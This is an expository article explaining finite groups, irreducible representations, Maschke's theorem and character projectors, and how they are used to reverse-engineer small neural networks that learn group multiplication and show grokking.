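# Using irreducible representations to reverse-engineer networks that learn group operations

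## Networks trained to multiply in a finite group

A finite group is a finite set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set, in a way that behaves like the composition of symmetries. Examples include adding hours on a clock face and shuffling a fixed number of cards. A small neural network can learn such a rule from examples. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes group multiplication as a standard testbed for small-scale work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a trained network's weights what the network computes.

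Networks trained to multiply in a finite group are attractive to study partly because there are few enough inputs to test them all, and the right answers are undisputed. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, contrasts this with the study of refusal in chat models, where no single ground truth settles how the network ought to behave. Another attraction is that mathematicians already had a detailed theory of finite groups. Representation theory, which turns group elements into matrices, provides a way to break up any quantity that depends on a group element into pieces corresponding to the group's irreducible representations, or irreps. Determining whether a trained network computes with those pieces is a separate and harder problem.

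### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements $a$ and $b$ into an element $ab$ of the set. Bracketing must make no difference, so that $(ab)c = a(bc)$. There must be an identity element $e$ with $ea = ae = a$ for every $a$, and every $a$ must have an inverse $a^{-1}$ with $aa^{-1} = a^{-1}a = e$.

The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a group under addition mod 5, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 5. For example, 3 and 4 combine to 2. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 2 is 3. This is the cyclic group $C_5$. It is abelian, meaning that the order of the operands doesn't affect the result.

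The six permutations of three objects form the group $S_3$, the smallest group in which the order of multiplication matters. Let 231 stand for the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and let $ab$ mean "apply $b$, then $a$". Then 213 times 321 is 312, while 321 times 213 is 231. Besides the identity 123, the group has three swaps (213, 321 and 132) and two cycles (231 and 312).

A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group under the same rule. In $S_3$, the permutations that leave object 3 in place form the subgroup $H = \{123, 213\}$. Multiplying every element of $H$ on the left by a fixed element $g$ gives the left coset $gH$, and multiplying on the right gives the right coset $Hg$. With $g = 321$, the left coset is $\{321, 231\}$, which holds exactly the permutations that send 3 to 1. The right coset is $\{321, 312\}$, which holds exactly those that send 1 to 3. Knowing which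 left coset of $H$ contains a permutation therefore tells us where it sends object 3. This is only partial information about the permutation, but several such facts together determine it.

The left cosets of a subgroup all have the same size and cover the group without overlapping, so the size of the subgroup divides the size of the group. Since 5 is prime, the only subgroups of $C_5$ are $\{0\}$ and the whole group. Knowing which coset an element belongs to therefore either identifies the element or gives no information about it. Explanations in terms of cosets can use far more subgroups in a group of permutations than in addition modulo a prime.

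Conjugation by $g$ turns a subgroup $H$ into the conjugate subgroup $gHg^{-1}$, the set of all $ghg^{-1}$ with $h$ in $H$. With $g = 321$, the subgroup that fixes object 3 becomes $\{123, 132\}$, which fixes object 1. Conjugate subgroups act in the same way, up to relabelling the objects. They also share cosets. For example, $\{321, 231\}$ is both a left coset of the subgroup that fixes 3 and a right coset of the subgroup that fixes 1. A subgroup that equals all its conjugates is called normal. In $S_3$, the identity and the two 3-cycles form a normal subgroup, and its left and right cosets coincide.

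### Representations, irreps and characters

A representation $\rho$ assigns an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ to each group element so that products go to products: $\rho(ab) = \rho(a)\rho(b)$. The size of the matrices is its dimension. (Machine learning uses "representation" for almost any internal encoding. Here the word has only the algebraic sense.)

The cyclic group $C_n$ has representations by rotations of the plane. For a whole number $k$, which plays the part of a frequency, the element $x$ goes to

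$$\rho_k(x) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos(2\pi kx/n) & -\sin(2\pi kx/n) \\ \sin(2\pi kx/n) & \cos(2\pi kx/n) \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $n = 5$ and $k = 1$, each step is a rotation of 72 degrees, so the elements 3 and 4 become rotations of 216 and 288 degrees. Multiplying their matrices adds the angles to give 504 degrees, which is the same rotation as 144 degrees and so represents 2, the sum of 3 and 4 mod 5. Setting $k = 2$ gives a second representation with steps of 144 degrees, while $k = 3$ and $k = 4$ repeat these two with the rotation reversed.

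Some representations contain smaller ones. The obvious way to represent $S_3$ with matrices is to let each permutation shuffle the three coordinates of a vector $(x, y, z)$. No shuffle changes a vector whose coordinates are all equal, so the line of such vectors is an invariant subspace, meaning that every matrix of the representation maps it into itself. The plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero is also invariant. An irrep is a representation with no invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space, so this three-dimensional representation is not an irrep. The representation of $C_5$ by rotations of the plane is an irrep over the real numbers, because a turn of 72 degrees moves every line through the origin. Over the complex numbers, it splits into two one-dimensional representations. Network weights are real, but authors in this literature use both conventions.

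$S_3$ has three irreps. The trivial one sends every element to the number 1. The sign irrep sends a permutation to $+1$ if it takes an even number of swaps to build and to $-1$ if it takes an odd number, so the cycles get $+1$ and the swaps $-1$. The remaining irrep is the action on the plane of vectors that sum to zero. There the three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the cycles rotate it and the swaps reflect it:

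$$\rho(231) = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(132) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(213) = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third matrix has to be the product of the first two because 231 times 132 is 213. The other three matrices come from further products.

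The character of a representation maps each group element to the trace of its matrix (the sum of the diagonal entries). Conjugation does not change the trace, so all three swaps share a value, and so do the two cycles.

| Irrep of $S_3$ | Identity | Each swap | Each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 0 | −1 |

In general, the largest value in each row is in the identity column. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gives a short proof for real representations. In a group of $n$ elements, $\rho(g)$ multiplied by itself $n$ times is the identity matrix, so each of its eigenvalues has absolute value 1. If the representation has dimension $d$, the trace is the sum of $d$ such eigenvalues. It can equal $d$ only if they are all 1, which means $\rho(g)$ is the identity matrix. In the two-dimensional irrep of $S_3$,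 only the identity element has trace 2. In the sign irrep, half the group has trace 1, so the trace does not single out the identity element. A representation is called faithful if it gives different elements different matrices, and only the two-dimensional irrep of $S_3$ is faithful.

### The task and the usual network

In the group composition task, a network receives two elements $a$ and $b$ of a fixed group as bare symbols and has to predict $ab$. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of such products. They point out that addition mod 96 and multiplication of the nonzero remainders mod 97 are the same task for a network, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. The network can't use decimal digits or arrangements of objects, so any structure in its weights has to come from the table.

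Most work on general groups uses a simpler network than a transformer, following Chughtai and colleagues, who trained theirs on $S_5$, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. They used 40 per cent of the 14,400 entries in its multiplication table for training and the rest for testing. Each input, $a$ or $b$, is a one-hot vector, a list of 120 numbers that are all zero except for a 1 at the element's position. Separate left and right embedding matrices turn $a$ and $b$ into 256 numbers each. A linear layer combines these into 128 sums, one for each hidden neuron. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an unembedding matrix converts the 128 results into 120 scores, or logits, one for each group element. The network's answer is the element with the highest logit. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this design in *Grokking Group Multiplication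 with Cosets* so that they could compare results.

Nothing nonlinear happens between the embeddings and the hidden layer, so the two matrices on each side collapse into one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, use this to write the whole network in a line. In slightly different notation, the logit for a candidate answer $c$ is

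$$f(c \mid a, b) = \beta(c) + \sum_i u_i(c)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(l_i(a) + r_i(b)\big),$$

where $i$ runs over the hidden neurons and $\beta$ is an offset that some versions leave out.

Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector selects one column, so neuron $i$ receives a single number, $l_i(a)$, from the left input. There is one such number for each group element, so $l_i$ is a real-valued function on the group. So are $r_i$, for the right input, and $u_i$, which determines how much the neuron's output raises or lowers the logit of each candidate. Apart from the offset, a network with 128 neurons trained on $S_5$ therefore consists of 384 functions on a group of 120 elements. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, take the same view of a network that squares its sums where the others apply a ReLU.

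Suppose, for example, that $l_i$ is the sign of the permutation $a$ and $r_i$ is minus the sign of $b$. Their sum is 0 when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, 2 when $a$ is even and $b$ is odd, and $-2$ in the opposite case, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron could therefore be described without listing its weights, since it is active only when $a$ is even and $b$ is odd, and the product is then odd.

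The left and right functions have to differ if the group is not abelian. If $l_i = r_i$ for every neuron, swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves each sum unchanged, so the network gives the same answer for $ab$ and $ba$. The ReLUs are also necessary. Without them, the logit of $c$ would be a number that depends on $c$ and $a$ plus a number that depends on $c$ and $b$ (the offset can go into either). For a fixed $a$, each $c$ is the product of $a$ with exactly one $b$, so the sum of the correct answers' logits over the whole multiplication table includes the first number exactly once for each pair of $c$ and $a$. Similarly, it includes the second number exactly once for each pair of $c$ and $b$. This sum equals the total for the average candidate, so the correct answer cannot have the highest logit for every $a$ and $b$.

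These networks usually show grokking, meaning that they fit the training examples early and generalise to unseen ones only much later. When Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division mod 97, its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within a thousand optimisation steps, but accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Grokking also occurs outside group tables. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports weaker forms of it on images, film reviews and molecules, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. A network that gets thousands of unseen products right has learned more than a list of memorised answers, so there is some general rule in its weights to look for.

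### What would make the split usable

By Maschke's theorem, any function on a finite group is a sum of parts that belong to the group's irreps. This is true of the functions $l_i$, $r_i$ and $u_i$ of a trained network, but also of the random values they had before training. We therefore learn nothing about the network from the fact that this decomposition exists. The question is whether a researcher can use it to identify the algorithm that the network runs. Levine rightly distinguishes the theorem that an algorithm built on irreps gives correct products from the empirical finding that trained networks implement one.

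The parts must meet four conditions to be usable. First, we must be able to compute them, which for a group with known irreps takes linear algebra on a few hundred lists of numbers. Second, the network must use few of them. $S_5$ has seven irreps, and if every neuron used all seven in comparable amounts, a part-by-part description of the network would be no shorter than a list of its weights.

The next step is to derive an algorithm from the parts, which means specifying how the numbers $l_i(a)$ and $r_i(b)$ turn into a logit that is higher for $ab$ than for the other 119 candidates. Knowing that the weights lie in the sign irrep and a four-dimensional one is not enough to specify this.

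Finally, the explanation must be tested in ways that could prove it wrong. A pattern in the weights can correlate with the right answer without contributing to it. Levine notes that the only way to show that the network uses the pattern is to change the component in question and see whether the output changes. Stander and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same group as Chughtai and colleagues and saw the same concentration of the weights in a few irreps, but they inferred a different algorithm. They judged most of the evidence for the earlier account to be equally consistent with their own. Wu and colleagues re-examined these networks and found structure that both teams had missed. They set a stricter standard: an explanation should let a computer guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network in less time than it takes to try every input.

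## Splitting functions on a group into irreducible parts

Each of the functions $l_i$, $r_i$ and $u_i$ in a network trained on $S_5$ is a list of 120 numbers. Maschke's theorem makes it possible to split such a list into a sum of parts that each belong to a single irrep. When $S_3$ permutes the coordinates of $(x, y, z)$, for example, the line of vectors with equal coordinates and the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero are both invariant, and together they span the space. The theorem guarantees that every invariant subspace has an invariant complement like this when the group is finite and the matrices are real or complex, which is not obvious from the definition of a representation.

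Let $\rho$ be a representation of a finite group $G$ on a vector space $V$, and let $W$ be an invariant subspace. Maschke's theorem says that $V$ has another invariant subspace $W'$ such that every vector of $V$ is, in exactly one way, the sum of a vector from $W$ and a vector from $W'$. If $W$ or $W'$ is not an irrep, it can be split again in the same way. The dimensions shrink each time, so the process ends with $V$ as a direct sum of irreps. This property of $V$ is called complete reducibility. The theorem requires that $|G|$, the number of elements in the group, not be zero in the number system the matrix entries come from.

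### The proof by averaging

A complement of $W$ is easy to find, because any basis of $W$ extends to a basis of $V$ and the added vectors span a complement. Newton (2016), in *M3/4/5P12 Group Representation Theory*, points out that the content of the theorem is that the group's matrices map some complement to itself. He proves this by averaging, as does *Introduction to representation theory* (2009).

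Start with any complement $\hat W$, invariant or not. Let $P$ be the projection onto $W$ along $\hat W$, which leaves the vectors of $W$ alone and sends those of $\hat W$ to zero. If $P$ commuted with every $\rho(g)$, then $\hat W$ would already be invariant. Usually it does not, so replace it with the average

$$\bar P = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \rho(g)\, P\, \rho(g^{-1}).$$

Each term applies $\rho(g^{-1})$ to a vector, then $P$, then $\rho(g)$. The outputs of $\bar P$ lie in $W$, because $P$ maps every vector into $W$ and $\rho(g)$ maps $W$ to itself.

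Now take a vector $w$ in $W$. The vector $\rho(g^{-1})w$ is in $W$ too, so $P$ does not change it, and $\rho(g)$ turns it back into $w$. All $|G|$ terms therefore equal $w$, and so does their average, $\bar P w$. So $\bar P$ is again a projection onto $W$. Any vector $v$ is the sum of $\bar P v$, which lies in $W$, and $v - \bar P v$, which $\bar P$ sends to zero. The vectors that $\bar P$ sends to zero thus form a complement $W'$ of $W$.

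It remains to check that $W'$ is invariant. For any $h$ in $G$,

$$\bar P \rho(h) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g} \rho(g) P \rho(g^{-1}h) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{\ell} \rho(h\ell) P \rho(\ell^{-1}) = \rho(h) \bar P.$$

In the middle step, we substitute $g = h\ell$. As $\ell$ runs through the group, so does $h\ell$, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. If $\bar P y = 0$, then $\bar P \rho(h) y = \rho(h) \bar P y = 0$, so $\rho(h)y$ is also in $W'$, which completes the proof.

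For $S_3$, let $W$ be the line of vectors with equal coordinates, and take the plane $z = 0$ as its initial complement. This plane is not invariant, since a swap can move a nonzero number into third place. The projection $P$ sends $(x, y, z)$ to $(z, z, z)$. Over the six permutations, each coordinate lands in third place twice, so $\bar P$ sends $(x, y, z)$ to the vector whose coordinates all equal $(x+y+z)/3$. The vectors that $\bar P$ sends to zero are the ones whose coordinates sum to zero, and they form the invariant plane.

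We divide by $|G|$ only to turn $|G|w$ back into $w$. In a number system where $|G|$ equals zero, the sum would send all of $W$ to zero, and no rescaling could fix this. Mathlib's *Maschke's theorem*, a version for the proof checker Lean, requires $|G|$ to have an inverse in the number system, which is exactly the condition that allows the division.

### Two representations that do not split

Arithmetic modulo a prime $p$ is a number system of the troublesome kind. The remainders 0 to $p - 1$ form a field, meaning that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero, and adding 1 to itself $p$ times gives 0. Over this field, the cyclic group $C_p$ has the representation

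$$n \mapsto \begin{pmatrix} 1 & n \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with generator} \qquad 1 \mapsto \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying two of these matrices adds their top right entries. Since $p$ counts as 0, the generator's $p$th power is the identity matrix, as required.

The line of vectors $(x, 0)$ is invariant. A complement would have to be a second invariant line, spanned by some $(x, y)$ with $y \neq 0$. The generator sends this vector to $(x + y, y)$, which is a multiple of $(x, y)$ only if $y = 0$, so there is no such line. The averaging argument breaks down where one would expect. If $P$ keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second, its conjugate by $n$ is

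$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -n \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum of all $p$ conjugates has $p$ in the top left corner. The proof needs to divide this entry by $p$ to get 1, which is impossible here because $p = 0$.

*Introduction to representation theory* shows that the condition on $|G|$ is exact. Whenever $|G|$ is zero in the field, the space of functions on the group fails to split. The constant functions form an invariant line in it, and the only possible complement is the space of functions with values that sum to zero. But the constant functions belong to that space too, because $|G|$ copies of 1 add up to 0. (Algebraists call an algebra semisimple if all its representations are completely reducible, and some operations that are not groups lead to algebras without this property.)

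This obstacle never arises for a trained network, even one that has learned addition mod 97, because the network's weights are real numbers and 97 is not zero in the real numbers. The remainders mod 97 only label the inputs.

With real entries, the same matrices represent the integers under addition, and Newton uses this shear to show that the theorem fails for infinite groups. The same argument rules out a second invariant line. Averaging over the group no longer involves a finite sum, and averaging over more and more elements does not help. The mean of the conjugates for $n$ from 0 to $N - 1$ has $-(N-1)/2$ in its top right corner, which grows in magnitude without limit as $N$ increases.

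The shear sends $(x, 1)$ to $(x + n, 1)$, so it describes a device that keeps a running total in one coordinate and adds $n$ to it. A network that had to add integers of any size might well work this way, and a list of irreps would not describe its computation. In a finite cyclic group, the total would have to return to its starting value after $|G|$ steps, but a shear with real entries never brings it back.

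An infinite group can still have representations that split. For example, the integers can act on the plane by rotations, with $n$ rotating it by $n$ times a fixed angle. A finite-dimensional representation of any group is completely reducible if its matrices preserve an inner product, because the vectors perpendicular to an invariant subspace form an invariant complement. *Introduction to representation theory* uses this for a second proof of Maschke's theorem over the complex numbers. It sums any inner product over the group to get one that the group's matrices preserve. The shear preserves no inner product, because repeating it makes the vector $(0, 1)$ arbitrarily long.

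### The regular representation

To apply the theorem to weights, we let $V$ be the space of all functions on $G$, which has $|G|$ dimensions, one for each element of $G$. The one-hot vector $e_x$ is the function that is 1 at $x$ and 0 elsewhere. Each $g$ acts on $V$ through the permutation matrix $L_g$, which moves $e_x$ to $e_{gx}$. This action is called the regular representation. It suits the group composition task because the network receives elements as one-hot vectors, so $L_g$ describes how a weight function changes when every input $x$ is renamed $gx$. Permutation matrices preserve the dot product, so we can take the invariant complements to be perpendicular subspaces.

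Over the complex numbers, the regular representation contains every irrep of the group, and an irrep of dimension $d$ occurs $d$ times. Newton derives the number of copies by counting the independent linear maps from the regular representation to the irrep that commute with the group's action. Such a map is determined by where it sends $e_e$, the one-hot vector of the identity, since every other $e_g$ is $L_g e_e$. It can send $e_e$ to any vector in the irrep, so there are $d$ independent maps, which equals the number of copies.

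The $d$ copies together make up the isotypic block of the irrep, which has $d^2$ dimensions. The blocks fill the whole space, so

$$\sum_{\text{irreps}} d^2 = |G|.$$

For $S_3$ the formula gives $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$. The seven irreps of $S_5$ have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and $1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120$. The formula can also be used to check that a list of irreps is complete. The squared dimensions of the trivial, sign and two-dimensional irreps of $S_3$ already sum to 6, so $S_3$ has no fourth irrep.

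The entries of an irrep's matrices form a basis for its block. For each row $i$ and column $j$, the entry $\rho_{ij}(g)$ is a function on the group. For $S_3$, the two-dimensional irrep gives four functions, and the trivial and sign irreps give one each, for a total of six.

| Function | 123 | 231 | 312 | 132 | 213 | 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
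| $\rho_{11}$ | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| $\rho_{12}$ | 0 | −√3/2 | √3/2 | 0 | √3/2 | −√3/2 |
| $\rho_{21}$ | 0 | √3/2 | −√3/2 | 0 | √3/2 | −√3/2 |
| $\rho_{22}$ | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any two rows of this table are orthogonal, meaning that their products, added over the six elements, come to zero. *Introduction to representation theory* proves that for every finite group, if the matrices of each irrep preserve lengths, entries from different irreps are orthogonal, and so are entries from different positions in the same irrep. The squares of a single entry add up to $|G|/d$ over the group, which is 3 for each of the last four rows. Every function on $S_3$ is therefore a combination of the six rows in exactly one way. The coefficient of each row is the sum of the function's products with that row, divided by the sum of the row's squares.

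For a cyclic group, the matrix entries of the irreps are cosines and sines of different frequencies, so splitting a function into irreps is the discrete Fourier transform. For other groups, the split plays the same role, with irreps in place of frequencies.

### Computing the part that belongs to one irrep

The character of an irrep is enough to extract its block, without any choice of matrices. For an irrep with dimension $d$ and character $\chi$, the projector onto its block is

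$$P = \frac{d}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \overline{\chi(g)}\, L_g,$$

where the bar denotes complex conjugation and makes no difference to a real character. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, use this formula to compute the blocks before any training takes place. Row $x$ and column $y$ of the matrix $P$ contain $\frac{d}{|G|}\overline{\chi(xy^{-1})}$, so anyone with the group's multiplication table and its characters can write it down.

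This works because of Schur's lemma. Suppose a linear map takes a complex irrep to itself and commutes with all the group's matrices. The map has some eigenvalue, and the vectors it multiplies by that eigenvalue form an invariant subspace. An irrep's only nonzero invariant subspace is the whole space, so the map multiplies every vector by that eigenvalue.

The projector $P$ commutes with every $L_g$, because conjugation does not change a character. On each copy of an irrep with character $\psi$, it therefore multiplies by some number, and the trace of $P$ on that copy reveals which. The trace is

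$$\frac{d}{|G|} \sum_{g} \overline{\chi(g)}\, \psi(g).$$

Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so if $\psi$ belongs to another irrep, the trace is 0 and $P$ sends that copy to 0. If $\psi = \chi$, the sum is $|G|$ and the trace is $d$. The copy has $d$ dimensions, so $P$ multiplies it by 1. For example, take the character of the two-dimensional irrep of $S_3$ and sum over the identity, swaps and cycles, in that order. Its product with the trivial character sums to $2 + 0 - 2 = 0$, and its product with itself sums to $4 + 0 + 2 = 6$.

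For this irrep, $d/|G| = 1/3$, and the swaps drop out of the formula:

$$P = \tfrac13 \left( 2I - L_{231} - L_{312} \right).$$

With the elements in the order 123, 231, 312, 132, 213, 321, this is

$$P = \frac13 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

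$P$ takes a function's values on the three even permutations and subtracts their mean from each, then does the same for the three odd permutations. The part it removes depends only on whether a permutation is even or odd, so it belongs to the trivial and sign irreps. The diagonal entries of $P$ add up to 4, the dimension of the block.

Consider the function that is 1 at the identity and 0 at the other five elements. Its trivial part is its overall mean, 1/6 everywhere. Its sign part is 1/6 on the even permutations and −1/6 on the odd ones. The projector turns it into

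$$\left( \tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, 0, 0, 0 \right),$$

and the three parts add up to the original function. Since the parts are orthogonal, the sums of their squares also add up to that of the original, which is 1. The trivial and sign parts contribute $6 \times 1/36 = 1/6$ each, and the two-dimensional part contributes $4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3$. A function supported on any other single element has the same shares. In a general group, the share of an irrep in such a function is a diagonal entry of its projector, $\frac{d}{|G|}\chi(e) = d^2/|G|$.

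### Irreps over the real numbers

Schur's lemma and the count of copies rely on complex numbers, but network weights are real. Every irrep of a permutation group $S_n$ has a basis in which all its matrices are real, so the blocks of $S_3$ and $S_5$ have the same sizes over the real numbers as over the complex numbers. An irrep with such a basis is of real type.

The cyclic group $C_5$, by contrast, has irreps of complex type. Its irreps over the complex numbers are all one-dimensional, and the one with frequency $k$ sends $x$ to $e^{2\pi i k x/5}$. For $k \neq 0$, the irrep is of complex type because some of these values are not real, and its conjugate has frequency $-k$. In a real function, the coefficients of these two irreps are complex conjugates, so their blocks merge into one two-dimensional real block, spanned by the cosine and sine of frequency $k$. Hence $C_5$ has real blocks of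 dimensions 1, 2 and 2. In general, a conjugate pair of irreps of dimension $d$ has a real block of dimension $2d^2$, whose projector is the sum of the two complex projectors.

There is a third possibility. As *On Higher Frobenius-Schur Indicators* recounts, Frobenius and Schur realised that an irrep may have a real character and still not have real matrices in any basis. Such an irrep is of quaternionic type. They introduced a number, the indicator, that tells the three types apart:

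$$\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \chi(g^2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{real type} \\ 0 & \text{complex type} \\ -1 & \text{quaternionic type.} \end{cases}$$

In the two-dimensional irrep of $S_3$, the identity and the three swaps all square to the identity and contribute 2 each. The cycles square to cycles and contribute −1 each. The total is 6, so the indicator is 1.

The standard example of quaternionic type is the group $Q_8$, whose elements are $\pm 1$, $\pm i$, $\pm j$ and $\pm k$, with $i^2 = j^2 = k^2 = -1$ and $ij = k$. It has a two-dimensional irrep with character 2 at 1, −2 at −1, and 0 elsewhere. Two elements square to 1 and six square to −1, so the sum of the character over the squares is $4 - 12 = -8$, and dividing by the group's order, 8, gives an indicator of −1. The block of this irrep is four-dimensional over both the real and the complex numbers. It splits into two copies of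 the two-dimensional irrep over the complex numbers but is a single irrep over the real numbers.

### What the theorem leaves open

Lecture notes from Durham University compare irreps to prime numbers. Just as a number always has the same prime factors, every way of splitting a representation into irreps gives the same kinds of irreps, with the same number of copies of each. However, different splits can use different subspaces for those copies. For example, if every group element acts as the identity on a plane, each line through the origin is invariant, so any two of these lines split the plane into irreps.

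The same freedom exists inside the four-dimensional block of $S_3$. For any nonzero vector $v$ in the plane on which the two-dimensional irrep $\rho$ acts, the two coordinates of $\rho(x)v$ are functions of $x$ that span a copy of the irrep. With $v = (1, 0)$ the copy is the span of $\rho_{11}$ and $\rho_{21}$, with $v = (0, 1)$ it is the span of $\rho_{12}$ and $\rho_{22}$, and $v = (1, 1)$ gives a third copy. Each line through the origin gives a different copy, and the block is the direct sum of any two of them.

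The whole block involves no such choice. Multiplying $x$ on the right by $h$ changes $\rho(x)v$ into $\rho(x)\rho(h)v$, so it carries the copy for $v$ to the copy for $\rho(h)v$. A subspace invariant under multiplication on both sides must therefore contain all of the copies or none, and Jeong and colleagues prove that the only projectors that commute with multiplication on both sides are sums of block projectors.

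Maschke's theorem thus gives canonical blocks but no canonical basis within them. Even choosing cosine and sine as the basis for a block of $C_n$ is a convention, because $\cos(2\pi k x/n + \varphi)$ lies in the same block for every phase $\varphi$. If a neuron's function $l_i$ lies wholly in the block of the six-dimensional irrep of $S_5$, it still has 36 coefficients, and the theorem doesn't determine which combination of them a network would use.

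Splitting a network's weights into irreducible parts does not show whether the network has learned to multiply. Jeong and colleagues trained networks on $S_5$ without weight decay, which is normally used to keep weights small. These networks fitted all their training examples by step 400, but their accuracy on unseen products never rose above chance in 100,000 steps. Their weights still split into seven blocks as exactly as those of a network that gets every product right. The sizes of the parts can be evidence of learning, though, if a few blocks contain much more of the weights than expected from their dimensions.

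The share expected by chance in an irrep of dimension $d$ is $d^2/|G|$. A neuron that responds to a single memorised element has exactly this share in each block, as the calculation for $S_3$ showed. Random weights have it on average, since independent random numbers of equal variance spread evenly over all directions. In $S_5$, the chance level is 0.8 per cent for each of the one-dimensional irreps, 13.3 per cent for the four-dimensional ones, 20.8 per cent for the five-dimensional ones and 30 per cent for the six-dimensional one. For 120 independent normal weights, the share in the six-dimensional irrep has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so a neuron with a third of its squared weight there is unremarkable. The same share in the sign irrep would be forty times the chance level. In a cyclic group of odd order $n$, the chance level for each nonzero frequency is $2/n$, or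 about 2 per cent for addition mod 97.

Jeong and colleagues compared trained embeddings with this baseline in twenty networks that had learned to multiply in $S_5$. They measured the share of the squared embedding weights in the block of one four-dimensional irrep. At random initialisation the share was about 0.133, as expected, and after training the median was 0.905. In eight of the twenty networks the share settled between 0.33 and 0.57, but these networks also generalised fully.

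## Finding which irreducible representations a network uses

Researchers first found this kind of concentration in a transformer that adds two numbers mod 113. It has one attention layer, which combines information about the two inputs, followed by 512 ReLU neurons. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. They treated each column of the embedding matrix as a function on the numbers 0 to 112 and took its discrete Fourier transform. Only six of the 56 nonzero frequencies had components of appreciable size, and the later layers made significant use of only five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

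For a frequency $k$, write $w = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding supplies the cosines and sines of $wa$ and $wb$. The attention layer and the neurons combine them by the addition formulas from trigonometry, for example

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$

and the output layer turns the results into $\cos w(a+b-c)$ for each candidate answer $c$. This is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Nanda and colleagues fitted the logits with five such cosines, one for each frequency. With only five coefficients, the fit explains 95 per cent of the variance of about 1.4 million logits. The neurons mostly specialise too: for 433 of the 512, a single frequency accounts for more than 85 per cent of the variance.

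They then deleted frequencies from the logits and measured the loss, which is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The loss rose considerably when they deleted any one of the five frequencies, but not when they deleted any other. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

### From frequencies to matrices

Chughtai and colleagues recognised these frequencies as irreps. The addition formulas are what we get by multiplying two of the rotation matrices $\rho_k$. Nothing in this depends on the matrices being rotations, so they proposed an algorithm for any finite group, called group composition via representations (GCR). For an irrep $\rho$ with character $\chi$, it has three steps:

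1. Map the inputs $a$ and $b$ to the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. Give each candidate $c$ the score $\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \chi(abc^{-1})$.

If $c = ab$, then $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, so the correct answer scores $d$, the largest value the character can take. A wrong candidate can tie with it only if $\rho$ maps some element other than $e$ to the identity matrix, so one faithful irrep is enough to get every product right.

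For 3 + 4 mod 5 with frequency 1, step 2 gives a rotation of 144 degrees. For each candidate $c$, step 3 turns this back by $72c$ degrees and takes the trace, which for a rotation by $\theta$ is $2\cos\theta$. The correct answer, $c = 2$, scores 2. Candidates 1 and 3 score 0.618, and candidates 0 and 4 score −1.618.

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −1.618 | 0.618 | 2 | 0.618 | −1.618 |
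| Frequency 2 | 0.618 | −1.618 | 2 | −1.618 | 0.618 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

One frequency already picks out the correct answer, but adding the second increases its lead from 1.38 to 5. Every frequency peaks at the correct answer, while the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other.

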